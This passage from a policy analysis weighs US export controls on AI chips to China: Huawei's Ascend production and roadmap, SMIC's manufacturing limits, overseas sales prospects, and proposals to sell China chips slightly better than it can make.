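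Chinese companies' purchases also differed from what the government wanted. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance bought Nvidia chips for as long as they could, and Huawei used dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung while it could get them. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward a goal of over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. According to Forrester, Xu said later that year that controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete. Huawei has an interest in appearing resilient, but its earlier purchases support Xu's account. Controls gave companies a commercial reason to do what the government had long wanted, much as being refused a Cray supercomputer did for India's weapons laboratories.

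The most lasting effect of the controls may be on software. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released a set of programming tools for Ascend chips. One of them lets developers use the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, so they rewrite less code when they change chips. Nvidia warned investors in its August quarterly report that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers. DeepSeek's tools could also make it easier for a company to go back to Nvidia.

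### Whether the money buys better chips

Huawei's AI chip revenue is small beside that of Nvidia, whose data center business earns $12 billion in less than two weeks. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach about $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86 percent of it. Those companies would together earn about $58 billion that year, roughly what Nvidia's data center business now earns in eight weeks.

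Huawei also had funding before it had the customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei earned about that much from AI chips in all of 2025, so the money must have come from its other businesses, investors or the state. China's state chip fund also put $2 billion into CXMT, the memory maker on which Huawei's output depends. With backing on this scale, Huawei would probably have kept developing AI chips even if Nvidia had taken more of its sales.

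Money alone can't easily remove the main obstacles to better Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that would close the gap, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese firms to build their own until after 2030. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent.

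Huawei plans to quadruple computing power per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or from putting more of them in each package. Either approach uses more of the silicon and memory that China is short of, and each failed package wastes more of both. In the longer term, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, a technique for stacking layers of logic. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship a stacked chip made with a much more advanced process.

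Revenue still helps Huawei by paying for engineers to fix software, and large orders give SMIC practice that should raise its yields. Customers also find faults that Huawei's own tests would miss. These gains would make each Ascend more useful and somewhat cheaper to produce, and they are the best argument that lost Nvidia sales strengthen Huawei. But they have not stopped the gap in chip performance from widening.

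The claim also treats two kinds of control as one. Controls on finished chips remove a competitor to Huawei, while controls on memory, chipmaking tools and access to TSMC limit what Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues concluded that with more memory, and so more chips, China would be better able to export its AI. Lifting the controls on memory and tools would therefore do more to create a rival supplier than keeping the controls on Nvidia's chips. Someone who accepts Huang's reasoning about customers could consistently support selling China more chips and fewer chipmaking tools.

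Defenders of chip exports have long argued, as Reinsch did about computers in 1998, that lost sales also weaken American companies. Nvidia's accounts give little support to this argument so far. Its total revenue rose 106 percent in the year to July 2026, and its forecast of $108 billion for the following quarter assumed no data center sales in China.

### Ascend chips in other countries

The argument that controls would give Huawei markets outside China helped end the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The rule would have capped the computing power that most countries could buy from American companies. Its critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, warned that governments unable to get enough Nvidia chips would turn to China. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also warned companies that using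 Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of those controls.

A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend units by 2026, which seemed to confirm the critics' prediction. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered its older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal.

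More than a year later, in September 2026, The Straits Times reported that Huawei was exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, but mentioned no deliveries to either country. The newspaper described Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. That autumn, Xu said Huawei had no plan for a full overseas expansion for the time being because it could not yet satisfy customers at home.

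His explanation fits the arithmetic. A country that wanted the computing power of 100,000 B300s would need about 500,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, a third of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Kessler also testified in June 2025 that he expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China. Huawei could still spare 3,000 chips, about 0.2 percent of a year's production, for a government whose choice would attract attention. A few such sales would be good publicity, but they would not make Huawei an alternative for a country that wants to train large models.

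The American threat of penalties may also have discouraged buyers, so the lack of deliveries does not prove that foreign governments have no interest in Ascends. The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad may test that interest. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. Operators there now have a reason to ask Huawei for chips. But before the rule, IFP projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese companies would grow in 2027 by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, about twice what Huawei will make for all its customers in 2026.

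Feith thinks chip sales figures leave out the more likely form of competition, in which Chinese companies use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell those to other countries. On this view, American firms could lose business abroad because of Nvidia's sales to China, even if Huawei never exported an Ascend. His claim that looser controls would "subsidize" Chinese self-reliance is persuasive for models and cloud services but weaker for chipmaking, because a Chinese company that spends $27,000 on an H200 cannot spend the same money on an Ascend.

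### Selling chips slightly better than China's

Some officials want to compete with Huawei for Chinese customers while keeping the best chips at home. They would let Nvidia sell chips to China that are slightly better than those Chinese companies can make in volume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies kept buying American chips. Under this approach, Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia chips, Huawei would lose sales, and American laboratories would still have much better hardware. Washington would raise the limit as Chinese chips improved.

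The proposal depends on which Chinese chip officials use as the benchmark.

- Against the 910C, which relies on a dwindling stock of foreign memory, the H200 is a modest step up.
- Against the 950PR, the chip that Huawei plans to make in the largest numbers with Chinese memory, the H200 is a large step up.
- Once the Ascend 960 is on sale, Washington would have to allow something better than the H200.
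- The Ascend 970, due in 2028, would come within a fifth of today's Blackwells, so a chip slightly better than it would be a Blackwell.

Officials would have to decide when Huawei is making a chip "in volume". If they accepted Huawei's announcements, the company could raise the American limit by publishing an ambitious roadmap. If they waited for proof, they would have to resolve the disagreements about memory and yields that make estimates of Ascend output differ.

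People who favor tighter controls object that restricting the quality of exported chips does not restrict how many are sold. The million H200s that the January 2026 rule could allow would roughly match Huawei's whole output for the year. A policy tied to Chinese capability would also need a limit tied to Chinese output, which that rule lacks.

They can also question whether the sales would hurt Huawei. As long as Huawei sells every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H200 frees an Ascend for the next company in line. Huawei's revenue would fall only if the extra supply forced it to cut prices, which it has been raising. American chips would take business from Huawei once it had more Ascends than customers, which may be years away. Selling now would give Chinese laboratories more computing power and do little harm to Huawei. Supporters of the middle position answer that developers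 are choosing their software now and may have learned to do without Nvidia by the time Huawei has chips to spare, which is a reasonable worry given DeepSeek's new tools.

Exporters, on the other hand, complain that a chip only slightly better than Huawei's is too weak to win customers back. Buyers have to weigh a small gain in speed against the risk that Washington will cut off the supply or that Beijing will punish them for buying American. A government that wants its own chip industry also has good reason to refuse chips offered with the stated aim of keeping its companies dependent. Beijing turned away the H20, and then most of the far more powerful H200s. Nvidia said in August that it could hardly offer a competitive data center chip that both governments would approve for wide sale in China.
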